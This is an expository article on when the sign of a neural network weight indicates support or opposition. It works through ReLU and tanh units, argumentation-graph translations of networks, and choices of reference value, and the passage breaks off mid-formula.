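# Interpreting weight signs in networks with nonnegative activations

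## Units, weights and nonnegative activations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, for instance the pixels of a photograph into a score for "dog" and a score for "cat". It consists of many small nodes called units or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the total and sends the resulting number to other units. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same while the inputs change.

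Whether a positive weight can be read as support for the receiving unit, and a negative weight as opposition to it, depends a good deal on which numbers the sending unit can output. This reading seems safest when the sending unit outputs only zero or positive numbers, as in many networks.

In symbols, let $a_j$ be the output of sending unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ the weight from $j$ to receiving unit $i$, and $b_i$ the bias of unit $i$. Then

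$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + b_i, \qquad a_i = f(z_i).$$

The total $z_i$ is the pre-activation, $f$ is the activation function, and $a_i$ is the activation. Each product $w_{ij}a_j$ is the contribution that one connection makes to the receiving unit's pre-activation. A connection's weight stays the same from one network input to the next, but its contribution varies with the sending unit's activation.

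*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through an example layer with three sending units, whose activations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three receiving units without biases. The table lists their weights and the results.

| Receiving unit | Weight from sender 1 (0.2) | Weight from sender 2 (0.4) | Weight from sender 3 (0.6) | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | −0.02 | 1.01 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
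| B | −1.22 | −0.03 | 3.05 | 1.574 | 1.574 |
| C | −3.33 | −4.50 | −0.92 | −3.018 | 0 |

Unit A's contributions are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which add up to 0.666. Unit C's contributions are all negative, so the activation function replaces their total with zero.

The function in this example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $f(z) = \max(0, z)$. It leaves positive totals unchanged and outputs zero for the rest, so its outputs are nonnegative and have no upper limit. Two older functions are the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. At a pre-activation of −2, ReLU gives 0, the logistic function about 0.12 and tanh about −0.96. Tanh is the logistic function rescaled and then shifted down by 1, $\tanh(z) = 2/(1+e^{-2z}) - 1$, and this shift allows its outputs to be negative.

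*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) classifies activation functions by how a unit responds to the opposite of an input pattern that strongly excites it. Tanh is antisymmetric because the unit's output is then strongly negative, while ReLU is one-sided because the output is zero. In a freshly initialised ReLU network, about half of the hidden units (those between input and output) output exactly zero. Logistic units never output exactly zero, and with small starting weights their outputs are close to one half.

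In some experiments in the same paper, Glorot and colleagues multiplied the outputs of half the ReLU units by −1 to balance each layer's average activation, and remarked that those units could be thought of as inhibitory neurons. Such a unit outputs zero or a negative number, so a positive weight leaving it can only lower the next pre-activation or leave it unchanged. Some later functions, such as GELU and Swish, resemble ReLU but can output slightly negative values.

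### A small network to work with

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two ReLU units and one output, with every bias equal to zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = 2h_1 - 3h_2.$$

The output $y$ has no activation function of its own, so it can be negative even though $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot.

At the input (3, 1), the pre-activation of $h_1$ is 3 − 1 = 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2. The pre-activation of $h_2$ is 1 − 3 = −2, and ReLU turns it into 0. So $y$ = 2 × 2 − 3 × 0 = 4. At (1, 3), the two activations are swapped, so $h_1$ is 0, $h_2$ is 2, and $y$ = 2 × 0 − 3 × 2 = −6.

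| Connection | Weight | Contribution at (3, 1) | Contribution at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1$ | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| $x_2 \to h_1$ | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| $x_1 \to h_2$ | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| $x_2 \to h_2$ | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| $h_1 \to y$ | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| $h_2 \to y$ | −3 | 0 | −6 |

In every row, the contribution either is zero or has the same sign as the weight, so the sign looks like a reliable label.

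Pairs like $h_1$ and $h_2$ are common. The ReLU unit $h_1$ outputs the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, or zero when $x_2$ is larger. The unit $h_2$ has the opposite incoming weights and covers the other case, so $h_1 - h_2$ equals $x_1 - x_2$ on every input. Glorot and colleagues noted that two rectifiers sharing parameters can recover antisymmetry this way, though doing so requires about twice as many hidden units. Here the outgoing weights differ in size, so $y$ is twice $x_1 - x_2$ when that difference is positive and three times it when negative.

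### Where "excitatory" and "inhibitory" come from

Physiologists had long known that irritating a muscle's nerve makes the muscle contract, but in the nineteenth century they found a nerve that did the reverse. In his Nobel lecture, *Inhibition as a Coordinative Factor*, Sherrington (1932) recalled that people found this too strange to accept for ten years, until the Webers declared in 1848 that the vagus nerve inhibits the heart muscle. In 1863 Setschenov saw a frog's limb reflexes weaken when he stimulated its exposed midbrain, the first experimental sign that inhibition also happens inside the nervous system.

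The lecture already contains much of the vocabulary later used for networks. Excitation and inhibition vary in degree and sum algebraically at the individual neuron, much as positive and negative contributions do in a pre-activation. An influence is inhibitory if it counts against the neuron's activity, even if it is too weak to overcome the excitation that arrives with it. A neuron can therefore be active while receiving inhibition.

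Sherrington reported no evidence that the impulses that lead to inhibition differ from those that lead to excitation. An impulse either arrives or doesn't, and the receiving end determines whether it excites or inhibits. A ReLU unit fits this picture fairly well, because its output is never negative and the sign of the connection's weight determines whether that output raises or lowers the receiving unit's input. A tanh unit fits it badly, because its output can be negative.

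By the 1980s, the standard terms among people who modelled the mind with networks were "excitatory" for a positive weight and "inhibitory" for a negative one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used the terms in the same sense in *Zoom In*, when they read algorithms off the weights of the vision model InceptionV1.

### Why the sign matters to people who read weights

Neuroscientists put great effort into mapping connectomes, the wiring diagrams of brains. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) pointed out that such a map shows only which weights are not zero. Neuroscientists would have to find out the sign and strength of each connection separately, but anyone studying an artificial network already has them.

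An explanation based on activations may hold only for the input that produced them. A weight describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where both appear, which is why Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call weights the most natural global components of a network. If the sign of a weight reliably gave the direction of an effect, we could know that direction for all inputs without running the network.

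The size of a weight is a less reliable guide than its sign. Glorot and colleagues observed that one can rescale the parameters of a ReLU network from layer to layer without changing what the network computes. In the small network above, doubling both weights into $h_1$ and halving the weight from $h_1$ to $y$, from 2 to 1, leaves every output the same, though the weight on $h_1$ now looks half as important. The factors must be positive, because multiplying the incoming weights of $h_1$ by −1 would turn it into a copy of $h_2$, and no change to its outgoing weight could undo that. Such rescaling can therefore change the size of a weight leaving a ReLU unit but not its sign.

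A given weight may still have no meaning that a person could state. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this for individual weights in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight passed only if its rule held up on ten further slices of text. In two models whose training had forced most weights to zero, 15% and just under 10% of the remaining weights passed. In two ordinary models, the rates were 1.5% and 0.4%. The experiment doesn't test signs, because the rules describe when a weight matters but not the direction of its effect. It does suggest that most weights in an ordinary network have no short description,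 even though they have a definite sign.

### A label needs a target

Units in artificial networks typically send both excitatory and inhibitory outputs, so the word "inhibitory" usually fits a single connection better than a whole unit. In brains, it is often fair to speak of "an inhibitory neuron", because Dale's principle holds that a biological neuron sends either only excitatory or only inhibitory outputs (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*).

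A sender often has positive weights to some units and negative weights to others, as in the layer from Feucht and Bau. Sender 1 has a positive weight to unit A and negative weights to B and C. Sender 3 has positive weights to A and B and a negative weight to C. Only sender 2 has the same sign throughout, and two of its three weights are close to zero. In the small network, $x_1$ has weight +1 to $h_1$ and −1 to $h_2$, so whether it is excitatory depends on the receiving unit.

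Networks can be built so that each unit has a single sign, at least for its direct connections and as long as its activations are not negative. Wang and colleagues do this by writing the matrix of weights between hidden units as a matrix of nonnegative numbers multiplied by a diagonal matrix of signs, so that all the weights leaving a unit share one sign.

Even in biology, whether a neuron excites or inhibits can depend on the target when its effect is indirect. Sherrington found that the same nerve, and probably the same nerve fibre, can lead to inhibition at one place and excitation at another. This is compatible with Dale's principle, because the fibre may excite an intermediate neuron that inhibits the next one. He took the fibre's effect "on a specified individual effector unit" to be fixed.

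Naming the unit is sometimes still too vague. At (3, 1), the connection from $x_2$ to $h_2$ raises the pre-activation of $h_2$ from −3 to −2, but the activation is zero either way. To be precise, a label should specify whether it describes the connection's effect on the pre-activation or on the activation.

### The residual stream and superposition

The residual stream is the vector in a transformer that each layer reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding (the input token's vector) and the outputs of all earlier layers, with no processing of its own.

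The entries of that sum can be negative. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would also leave the model's behavior unchanged. The sign of a single coordinate therefore means little by itself, as does the sign of a single weight into or out of it.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Some features therefore overlap, and reading one picks up a little of another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this effect interference.

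Superposition makes weight signs harder to interpret because a single unit may take part in several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections. That weight has only one sign, and there is no reason to expect it to suit every pair of meanings.

Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by computing weights between features instead of units. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that many of the strongest such weights correspond to meaningful computational relationships. It also describes a feature whose strongest links were to the tokens "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which were unrelated to its behaviour. Turner and colleagues warn more generally that superposition can produce large weights between components that never interact on real text. The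 sign of such a weight therefore describes an effect that does not occur on real text.

### The question

A connection is supporting, for a named target, if its effect on that target is never negative and sometimes positive. It is opposing if the effect is never positive and sometimes negative, and indeterminate if the effect is positive on some inputs and negative on others. These definitions don't specify what "effect" means. It could mean the contribution, the change in the target when the sending unit's activation rises slightly, or the change from removing the unit. They also don't specify the starting point relative to which a contribution is positive or negative, which so far has been an activation of zero.

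In the small network, $h_1$ seems to support $y$ and $h_2$ seems to oppose it, and the contributions at (3, 1) and (1, 3) agree with those labels. But those are only two of infinitely many inputs, and each hidden unit in this network is one step from the output. Does the sign of a weight determine the label for every input? If it does so only sometimes, what must be true of the sending unit, the route to the target and the way the effect is measured?

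## When a weight's sign gives the sign of a contribution

### Three measures of one connection

If a unit with activation $a$ sends a connection with weight $w$ to another unit, the receiving unit's pre-activation is $z = wa + c$, where $c$ is the sum of the bias and the contributions of all other senders. Each of the three possible meanings of "effect" can then be expressed as a number.

The contribution is $wa$. The sensitivity is the change in $z$ per unit increase in $a$ while $c$ stays fixed. Since $z = wa + c$ is a straight-line function of $a$, the sensitivity is exactly $w$ for every input and step size. The removal effect is the change in $z$ when we set $a$ to a reference value. If that value is zero, $z$ goes from $wa + c$ to $c$, so the removal effect is $-wa$.

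In the small network, the connection from $h_2$ to $y$ has weight −3, and the activation of $h_2$ is 2 at the input (1, 3). The contribution is −6 and the sensitivity is −3. The removal effect is +6, because $y$ rises from −6 to 0 when we switch $h_2$ off.

The removal effect has the opposite sign to the contribution, so labeling a sender from a removal experiment requires reversing the sign. For example, if the target falls when the sender is removed, the sender was supporting it. This is easy to get wrong, and the last part of this section describes a study that uses the opposite labels.

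In this section, we measure contributions relative to an activation of zero. If we instead used another reference value, such as the sending unit's average activation, even a ReLU unit's contribution could have the opposite sign to its weight.

### The sign rule

If a unit's activation $a$ is never negative, its contribution $wa$ to the next pre-activation never has the opposite sign to the weight $w$. The contribution has the same sign as $w$ when $a > 0$ and is zero when $a = 0$. A positive weight therefore makes the connection supporting and a negative weight makes it opposing, provided the unit is active on at least one input.

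When $a = 0$, the contribution is zero but the sensitivity is still $w$. Some ReLU units output zero on every input, so their outgoing connections always contribute zero. By this measure, those connections neither support nor oppose anything, whatever their weights.

The rule also fails when activations can be negative. If $w$ is nonzero and $a$ is positive on one input and negative on another, then $wa$ takes both signs, so the connection is indeterminate when measured by its contribution.

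Sensitivity does not require this condition. The weight multiplies $a$ after the sender's activation function has been applied, so the sensitivity is $w$ for ReLU, tanh or any other function. However, the sensitivity is the effect that a rise in $a$ would have, and a small change to the sender's inputs may not produce that rise. If a ReLU unit's pre-activation is −2, for example, a small change to its inputs leaves its activation at zero, so the weight passes no change to the receiving unit.

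The preceding points concern the effect on $z$. If the receiving unit's activation function $f$ never decreases, the contribution's effect on the unit's activation, $f(z) - f(z - wa)$, is either zero or has the same sign as $wa$. A nonzero contribution always changes the activation of a tanh or logistic unit, but it often leaves a ReLU unit's activation unchanged, as with the connection from $x_2$ to $h_2$ at (3, 1).

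### Negative activations and negative inputs

Suppose the sender is a tanh unit with $a = -0.5$ and the weight is +2. The contribution is −1, so $z$ is lower by 1 than it would be with the sender at zero. The sensitivity is +2, so any increase in the sender raises $z$. For example, if the sender rises from −0.5 to −0.4, its contribution goes from −1 to −0.8 and $z$ goes up by 0.2. Whether this unit supports its target therefore depends on whether we measure the contribution, which is negative, or the sensitivity, which is positive.

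ReLU networks have the same problem in their first layer, because the senders there are the inputs. Practitioners often standardise inputs by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes every value below the average negative. If petals average 4 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, a 1 cm petal enters the network as −1.5 and contributes −3 through a weight of +2. In the small network, $x_2$ has weight −1 to $h_1$ and seemed to oppose it at both inputs worked through earlier, but at (3, −1) it contributes +1.

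Standardisation can be undone without changing what the network computes. Since $w(x-\mu)/\sigma = (w/\sigma)x - w\mu/\sigma$, the subtracted average can move into the bias. The weight on the raw petal length is then +1 and its contribution is +1, with a constant of −4 in the bias, so the sum is still −3. The weight stays positive, but the contribution changes from negative to positive. The sign rule therefore covers the first layer if the inputs are raw lengths, pixel brightnesses, values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or yes/no features coded as 1 and 0, but not if they are standardised.

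### Support and attack in argument graphs

Formal argumentation, a branch of AI that models debates as graphs, provides a good test of the rule. The nodes are arguments and the edges are relations of "support" and "attack". Researchers in that field have translated neural networks into such graphs, so they had to decide which connections to call support and which to call attack.

Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, used a graph in which every argument starts with a base score between 0 (rejected) and 1 (accepted), which is its strength before the other arguments are considered. Supporters then raise this score and attackers lower it, which gives the final strength. In one of his examples, about whether to buy or sell a company's stock, one expert recommends selling, and two others contradict the premises and recommend buying.

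The translation goes unit by unit. Each unit becomes an argument, and its activation becomes the argument's final strength. Each connection becomes an edge, which is a support if the weight is positive and an attack if it is negative. Potyka worked with logistic units, whose outputs already lie between 0 and 1. A bias $b$ becomes the base score $\beta = 1/(1+e^{-b})$, and in the other direction $b = \ln(\beta/(1-\beta))$. The strength of argument $i$ is then

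$$s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}, \qquad z_i = \ln\frac{\beta_i}{1-\beta_i} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j,$$

which is the ordinary formula for a logistic unit in different notation. Take an argument with base score 0.5, so a bias of 0. A supporter of strength 0.8 with weight +1 adds 0.8, and an attacker of strength 0.3 with weight −2 takes away 0.6. The total is 0.2 and the final strength is about 0.55. In a layered network, one pass from input to output settles all the strengths.

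Potyka then checked the translation against properties that people in the field think any sensible measure of argument strength should have. Three of them correspond closely to the distinctions above:

| Property | What it requires | What it amounts to in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | An argument of strength 0 has no effect on others | The contribution is zero when $a = 0$ |
| Monotony | Adding attackers or removing supporters can only weaken an argument | Removal effects have the sign that the labels lead one to expect |
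| Reinforcement | Strengthening attackers or weakening supporters can only weaken an argument | Sensitivities have the sign of the weight |

He proved all three for weights of +1 and −1, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the weights. Monotony, which is the sign rule stated in terms of removal, does require that strengths are never negative. Reinforcement requires only an increasing activation function.

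Potyka's extended abstract of *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* explicitly links attacks and supports to the older vocabulary of inhibitory and excitatory connections, respectively. *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and back* (Giordano, 2021) instead translates networks into weighted rules of thumb. For example, the rule "typical penguins fly" might have a weight of −70, which is multiplied by the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a given bird flies. Because these degrees cannot be negative, the sign rule applies here too.

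### The same labels for tanh and ReLU

Potyka admitted that a translated network is as hard to understand as the original, because the graph has just as many nodes and edges. *SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) therefore shrinks the network before translating it. It also extends the translation to other activation functions. For an increasing function $\varphi$, the base score is $\beta = \varphi(b)$ and the strength is $\varphi(\varphi^{-1}(\beta) + \sum_j w_{ij}s_j)$. Positive weights are still labeled as support and negative weights as attack, whether the units are logistic, tanh or ReLU.

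With tanh, strengths range from −1 to 1, so a supporter can have negative strength. Suppose an argument with bias 0 has only one supporter, with strength −0.5 and a weight of +1. The argument's strength is tanh(−0.5), or about −0.46. Removing the supporter would raise it to 0, so Monotony fails. Reinforcement still holds, because raising the supporter's strength still raises the argument's. Under tanh, the labels in SpArX therefore describe sensitivity correctly but are unreliable as descriptions of contribution.

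ReLU raises a smaller difficulty. It has no inverse, because it sends every negative number to 0, so Ayoobi and colleagues define a substitute that returns positive numbers unchanged and gives 0 otherwise. The resulting graph doesn't reproduce the network exactly when a bias is negative, although they state that it does. A unit with bias −1 gets the base score ReLU(−1) = 0, which the substitute inverse leaves at 0, so the bias is lost. If the unit's contributions add up to 1.5, the network outputs 0.5 but the argument has strength 1.5. The edge labels are unaffected because they come from the weights alone, but an argument can have high strength while its unit outputs 0. Keeping the bias itself alongside the base score fixes this.

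The inputs to the first layer also need checking. An input's base score is its value, and by definition base scores must lie in the range of the activation function. For ReLU, this rules out negative inputs, so standardised data do not fit the definition.

### The XOR example

Ayoobi and colleagues illustrate the method on a network that computes "exclusive or": the output should be 1 if exactly one of the two inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has four hidden units, with these activations:

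| Input $(x_0, x_1)$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Target output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units 1 and 3 do nearly the same job, and so do units 2 and 4. To find such groups automatically, the method measures the distance between two units as the square root of the summed squared differences between their outputs over a dataset. Units 1 and 3 are 0.1 apart, units 2 and 4 are 0.8 apart, and units 1 and 2 are about 2.9 apart. A standard clustering algorithm, set to form two groups, puts unit 1 with unit 3 and unit 2 with unit 4.

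Each group then becomes a single unit. Its bias is the average of its members' biases. The weight from one group to another is the sum over the senders of their average weight to the receivers:

$$W_{C_1 \to C_2} = \sum_{i \in C_1} \frac{1}{|C_2|}\sum_{j \in C_2} w_{ji}.$$

Averaging over the receivers makes sense because one unit now represents all of them, and summing over the senders preserves their combined effect.

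In the resulting graph, $x_0$ attacks the group that is active at (0, 1), $x_1$ supports it, and the group supports the output. For the other group, the roles of $x_0$ and $x_1$ are reversed. Together the groups express the rule "$x_1$ and not $x_0$, or $x_0$ and not $x_1$". They are arranged like $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the small network, except that both groups push the output up. Since the inputs are 0 or 1 and the activations are never negative, every label in the graph correctly describes contributions as well as sensitivities.

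However, merging can hide the sign of an individual weight. If two senders in a group have weights of +1.5 and −0.5 to the output, the merged connection has weight +1 and appears as a support. This is roughly right for the pair, because the two units rise and fall together, but wrong for the unit with the negative weight, whose removal would raise the output.

The method also produces local explanations, which describe the network only near one input. Ayoobi and colleagues recompute the merged weights for these from the activations at nearby inputs, giving closer inputs more influence. They rank the connections by the size of weight times activation, while the global version uses the size of the weight alone. At (0, 1), the attack by $x_0$ on the active group has a weight but contributes nothing, because $x_0$ is 0.

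### Labels that change with the input

*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) also turns networks into argument graphs, but builds a new graph for each prediction. In its basic scheme, one unit supports another if weight times activation is positive on that input and attacks it if the product is negative. If the product is zero, there is no relation, and the graph omits any unit with no chain of relations to the output.

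The table below compares the schemes for one connection. The last column gives the conclusion about contributions over all inputs, assuming the ReLU unit is sometimes active and the tanh unit outputs both positive and negative values.

| Sender | Weight | Activation | Contribution | Potyka's rule, as extended in SpArX | Deep Argumentative Explanations | Over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
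| ReLU, active | +2 | 0.5 | +1 | support | support | supporting |
| ReLU, active | −2 | 0.5 | −1 | attack | attack | opposing |
| ReLU, inactive | +2 | 0 | 0 | support | no relation | supporting |
| tanh, positive | +2 | 0.5 | +1 | support | support | indeterminate |
| tanh, negative | +2 | −0.5 | −1 | support | attack | indeterminate |
| tanh, negative | −2 | −0.5 | +1 | attack | support | indeterminate |

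An edge can be labeled by the sign of its weight or by the sign of its contribution, which is the weight times the sender's activation. For ReLU senders, the two labels are never opposite, but an inactive unit contributes zero, so labeling by contribution drops its edge while labeling by weight keeps it. Logistic outputs are always positive, so the two labels always agree. With tanh senders, the labels are opposite whenever the sender's output is negative.

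Either label is valid. A label based on the weight shows which way the target would move if the sender's activation rose, and it stays the same for every input. A label based on the product of weight and activation shows which way the connection is pushing the target on the current input. Someone asking why a network gave a particular answer probably wants the product, but they need the weight to know what would change that answer.

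In their basic scheme, Albini and colleagues use the absolute value of an argument's activation as its strength, and they want stronger supporters to make stronger targets. They argue that tanh satisfies this because a larger contribution raises the receiving unit's activation. But raising a negative activation brings it closer to zero, which makes the target weaker. For example, a pre-activation of −1 gives an activation of about −0.76. If a supporter's contribution grows by 0.5, the activation rises to about −0.46, so the target's strength falls from about 0.76 to 0.46.

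Albini and colleagues' largest worked case with tanh avoids the problem. It is a small network for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict whether someone will reoffend within two years. Its eight hidden units apply tanh and then ReLU, so they output values between 0 and 1, and its inputs are categories coded as 0 or 1. Every nonzero contribution therefore has the sign of its weight. For this network, they add a third relation, "critical support", for a sender whose removal would switch the receiving unit off. If a unit's pre-activation is 0.3 and one sender contributes 0.5, removing that sender lowers the pre-activation to −0.2, and the unit outputs zero. A weight's sign cannot identify such a sender, because whether its removal switches the unit off depends on what the other senders contribute.

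A labelling that depends on activations can also differ between inputs that look alike. Albini and colleagues compared pairs of similar inputs, such as a news text and its retranslation from French, whose predicted probabilities differed by less than 5%. In their three networks, hidden-layer activations still differed by 19.2% to 41.3% on average. They see this as a reason to explain the inside of a network, since it may reach similar answers in different ways. It is also a reason not to generalise from the edges in one such graph.

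### What the faithfulness tests measure

Ayoobi and colleagues tested whether the shrunken networks still behave like the originals. They measured unfaithfulness as the sum of squared differences between the two networks' outputs, so lower is better. Their baseline was Hessian Aware Pruning, a compression method that deletes the parameters that least affect a network's error. They also compared the local explanations with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input.

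| Test | Dataset | Comparison method | SpArX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, 80% compression | Breast cancer | 1.00 (pruning) | 0.21 |
| Outputs, 80% compression | COMPAS | 0.26 (pruning) | 0.00 |
| Hidden and output activations, 80% compression | Breast cancer | 116.20 (pruning) | 2.34 |
| Outputs near one input, 80% compression | Iris flowers | 0.3212 (LIME) | 0.0707 |
| Outputs near one input, 80% compression | Breast cancer | 0.1623 (LIME) | 0.0156 |

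On a larger dataset of forest types, using networks with up to five hidden layers of 500 units, SpArX's local score never exceeded 0.0064, while LIME's ranged from about 0.24 to 0.37. The comparison with pruning is a little unfair, as Ayoobi and colleagues more or less concede, because people usually retrain a network after pruning it, and pruning was not designed to preserve a network's inner workings.

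These results show that merging similar units preserves what a network computes, but they don't test whether the labels "support" and "attack" are correct. The scores compare activations with activations, so swapping every label in the graph would leave them unchanged. All the hidden units in these experiments were ReLU units, and the sign rule is enough to establish that their labels are right about contributions. With tanh units the labels could be wrong, but this measure couldn't have detected the error.

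In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* (2025), Peacock, Mansi and colleagues computed influence scores for a logistic network, shrank the network with SpArX, and computed the scores again. They scored each unit with a gradient, the sensitivity of an output to a small change in the unit's base score. They scored each connection with its Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding the connection over the possible subsets of the others. The connection score is therefore related to the effect of removing the connection.

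Compression largely preserved the ranking of the unit scores. The rank correlation between the scores before and after compression was at least 0.82 at every compression level for all four datasets, and often above 0.95. The connection scores were less stable, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.89. Only 23% to 62% of the ten highest-scoring connections were still in the top ten after compression.

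The study does not establish that sensitivity survives compression and removal effects don't, because it used gradient scores only for units and removal scores only for connections. The networks differed too, with 10 to 100 units per hidden layer for the unit scores and only 2 to 10 for the connection scores, because Shapley values take so long to compute. Peacock and colleagues suggest trying gradient scores for connections, which would show whether the difference comes from the type of score or from scoring connections instead of units. Until someone does, readers of a compressed graph have better reason to trust a claim about an influential unit than one about an influential edge.

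### Two newer proposals

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, object that under Potyka's formula, an argument with base score 1 keeps a final strength of 1 however strong its attackers are. This is a fair objection for debates, but it hardly matters for networks because, as Potyka had pointed out, a base score of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite bias, which training never produces.

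A weight's sign can give the correct direction of a contribution even when the contribution barely changes the unit's activation. For example, a logistic unit with a bias of 10 has a base score of about 0.99995. An attacker of strength 1 and weight −1 lowers the unit's pre-activation from 10 to 9, but lowers its activation only to about 0.99988.

They also object to adding up supporters and attackers at all. If each argument has strength 1, two attackers and no supporters give a total of −2, and so do 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters, though the second debate looks nearly balanced. One of their remedies multiplies the total by its absolute value and divides by the combined strength of both sides. With seven attackers and five supporters, the result is −4/12, or about −0.33, instead of −2. More support still never lowers the result, but the effect of one supporter now depends on all the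 other arguments. A network's pre-activation is a plain sum, so this formula no longer describes an ordinary network.

Alfano and colleagues add that their approach extends readily to strengths between −1 and 1. That extension would still have the tanh problem, and the formula would also divide by zero when the combined strength is zero, as with a supporter of strength −0.5 and an attacker of strength 0.5.

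*Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) avoids interpreting hidden units. Gould and Toni note that translating a network into an argument graph does not give its hidden units meaning. In their system, the arguments are labelled training examples, such as pictures of animals and vehicles. Examples of the same class may only support each other, and examples of different classes may only attack each other. Neural networks set the strength of each example and relation, but not the sign of a relation between two examples. The strengths pass through a ReLU, so they are never negative, and a supporter can never lower its target directly. The sign rule therefore holds by design, and the nodes are examples that a person can look at. However, this is an alternative to reading signs off an existing network, and the hidden units of the networks that supply the strengths remain as opaque as before.

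### An "inhibitory" edge that supports its target

Argumentation researchers disagree about which number to label. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses a removal effect, and its labels are the reverse of the usual ones. The study examined Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. It used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

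Kendiukhov set 120 features in Geneformer to zero, one at a time, in 200 cells, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in every later feature's activation (after the removal minus before). He divided the average change by its standard deviation and kept a pair of features as an "edge" if the result's absolute value was above 0.5 and the change had the same sign in more than 70% of the cells. This gave 52,116 edges. The change was negative in 80.1% of them, and he calls these edges inhibitory.

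A negative change means that the later feature falls when the earlier one is removed, so the edge counts as support, both in the usual vocabulary and by the definitions here. Kendiukhov's reading of the biology fits this better than his label does. He interprets the negative edges as cases where the later feature depends on information from the earlier one. For one such edge, from a DNA-repair feature to a DNA-damage-response feature (score −1.87), he writes that the first "causally drives" the second. He lists another, between two DNA-metabolism features, as self-reinforcing.

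He calls the remaining edges, where removing the earlier feature raises the later one, excitatory. He explains the rise as release from suppression, which means the earlier feature was opposing the later one. The study's facts are consistent, and only its names are reversed for a reader used to weights. The "inhibitory dominance" in its subtitle means that supporting effects dominate, with a share ranging from 65.5% in scGPT to 89.4% in one of the Geneformer conditions.

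The strict labels need another qualification, because an edge is counted even if the change has the same sign in just over 70% of cells. In the rest, the change may be zero or have the opposite sign. If the sign does reverse in some cells, the edge is indeterminate, and we can say at most from its score that it is "supporting on average". The effects also pass through one or more layers, so their signs do not correspond to the sign of any single weight.

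The convention is useful for comparing the model with laboratory experiments. Kendiukhov compared his edges with experiments in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time and measured the others. Those experiments are also removals, so a fall in the model should match a fall in the cell, without reversing any signs. The directions agreed in 56.4% of gene pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

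## Choosing a reference: zero, the average and rival classes

Suppose a ReLU unit has a connection of weight +2 to the next unit, and its activation averages 3 over the dataset. When its activation is 1, its contribution measured from zero is +2, so the connection seems to support its target. Measured from the average, the contribution is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, meaning the receiving unit's pre-activation is 4 lower than it would be with the average activation.

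Both numbers are correct. The contribution measured from a reference value $r$ is $w(a - r)$, and the sign rule for nonnegative activations covers only $r = 0$. The contribution keeps the weight's sign on every input only if $a - r$ is never negative, so $r$ can't be higher than the unit's lowest activation. Zero meets this condition for every ReLU unit. The average doesn't meet it for any unit whose activation varies, because the activation is sometimes below average. Every nonzero connection from such a unit is indeterminate when measured from the average. Connections from tanh units get a fixed label if we measure from −1, since $a + 1$ is never negative.

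### Where the average comes from

The usual argument for the average comes from game theory. The Shapley value (1953) divides a team's winnings by giving each member the amount they add when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied this to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The members are the features, and the winnings of a set of features are the model's expected output when we know only those features.

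For a linear model $f(a) = b + \sum_j w_j a_j$ with independent features, the expected output when we know only the features in a set $S$ is

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \bar a_j,$$

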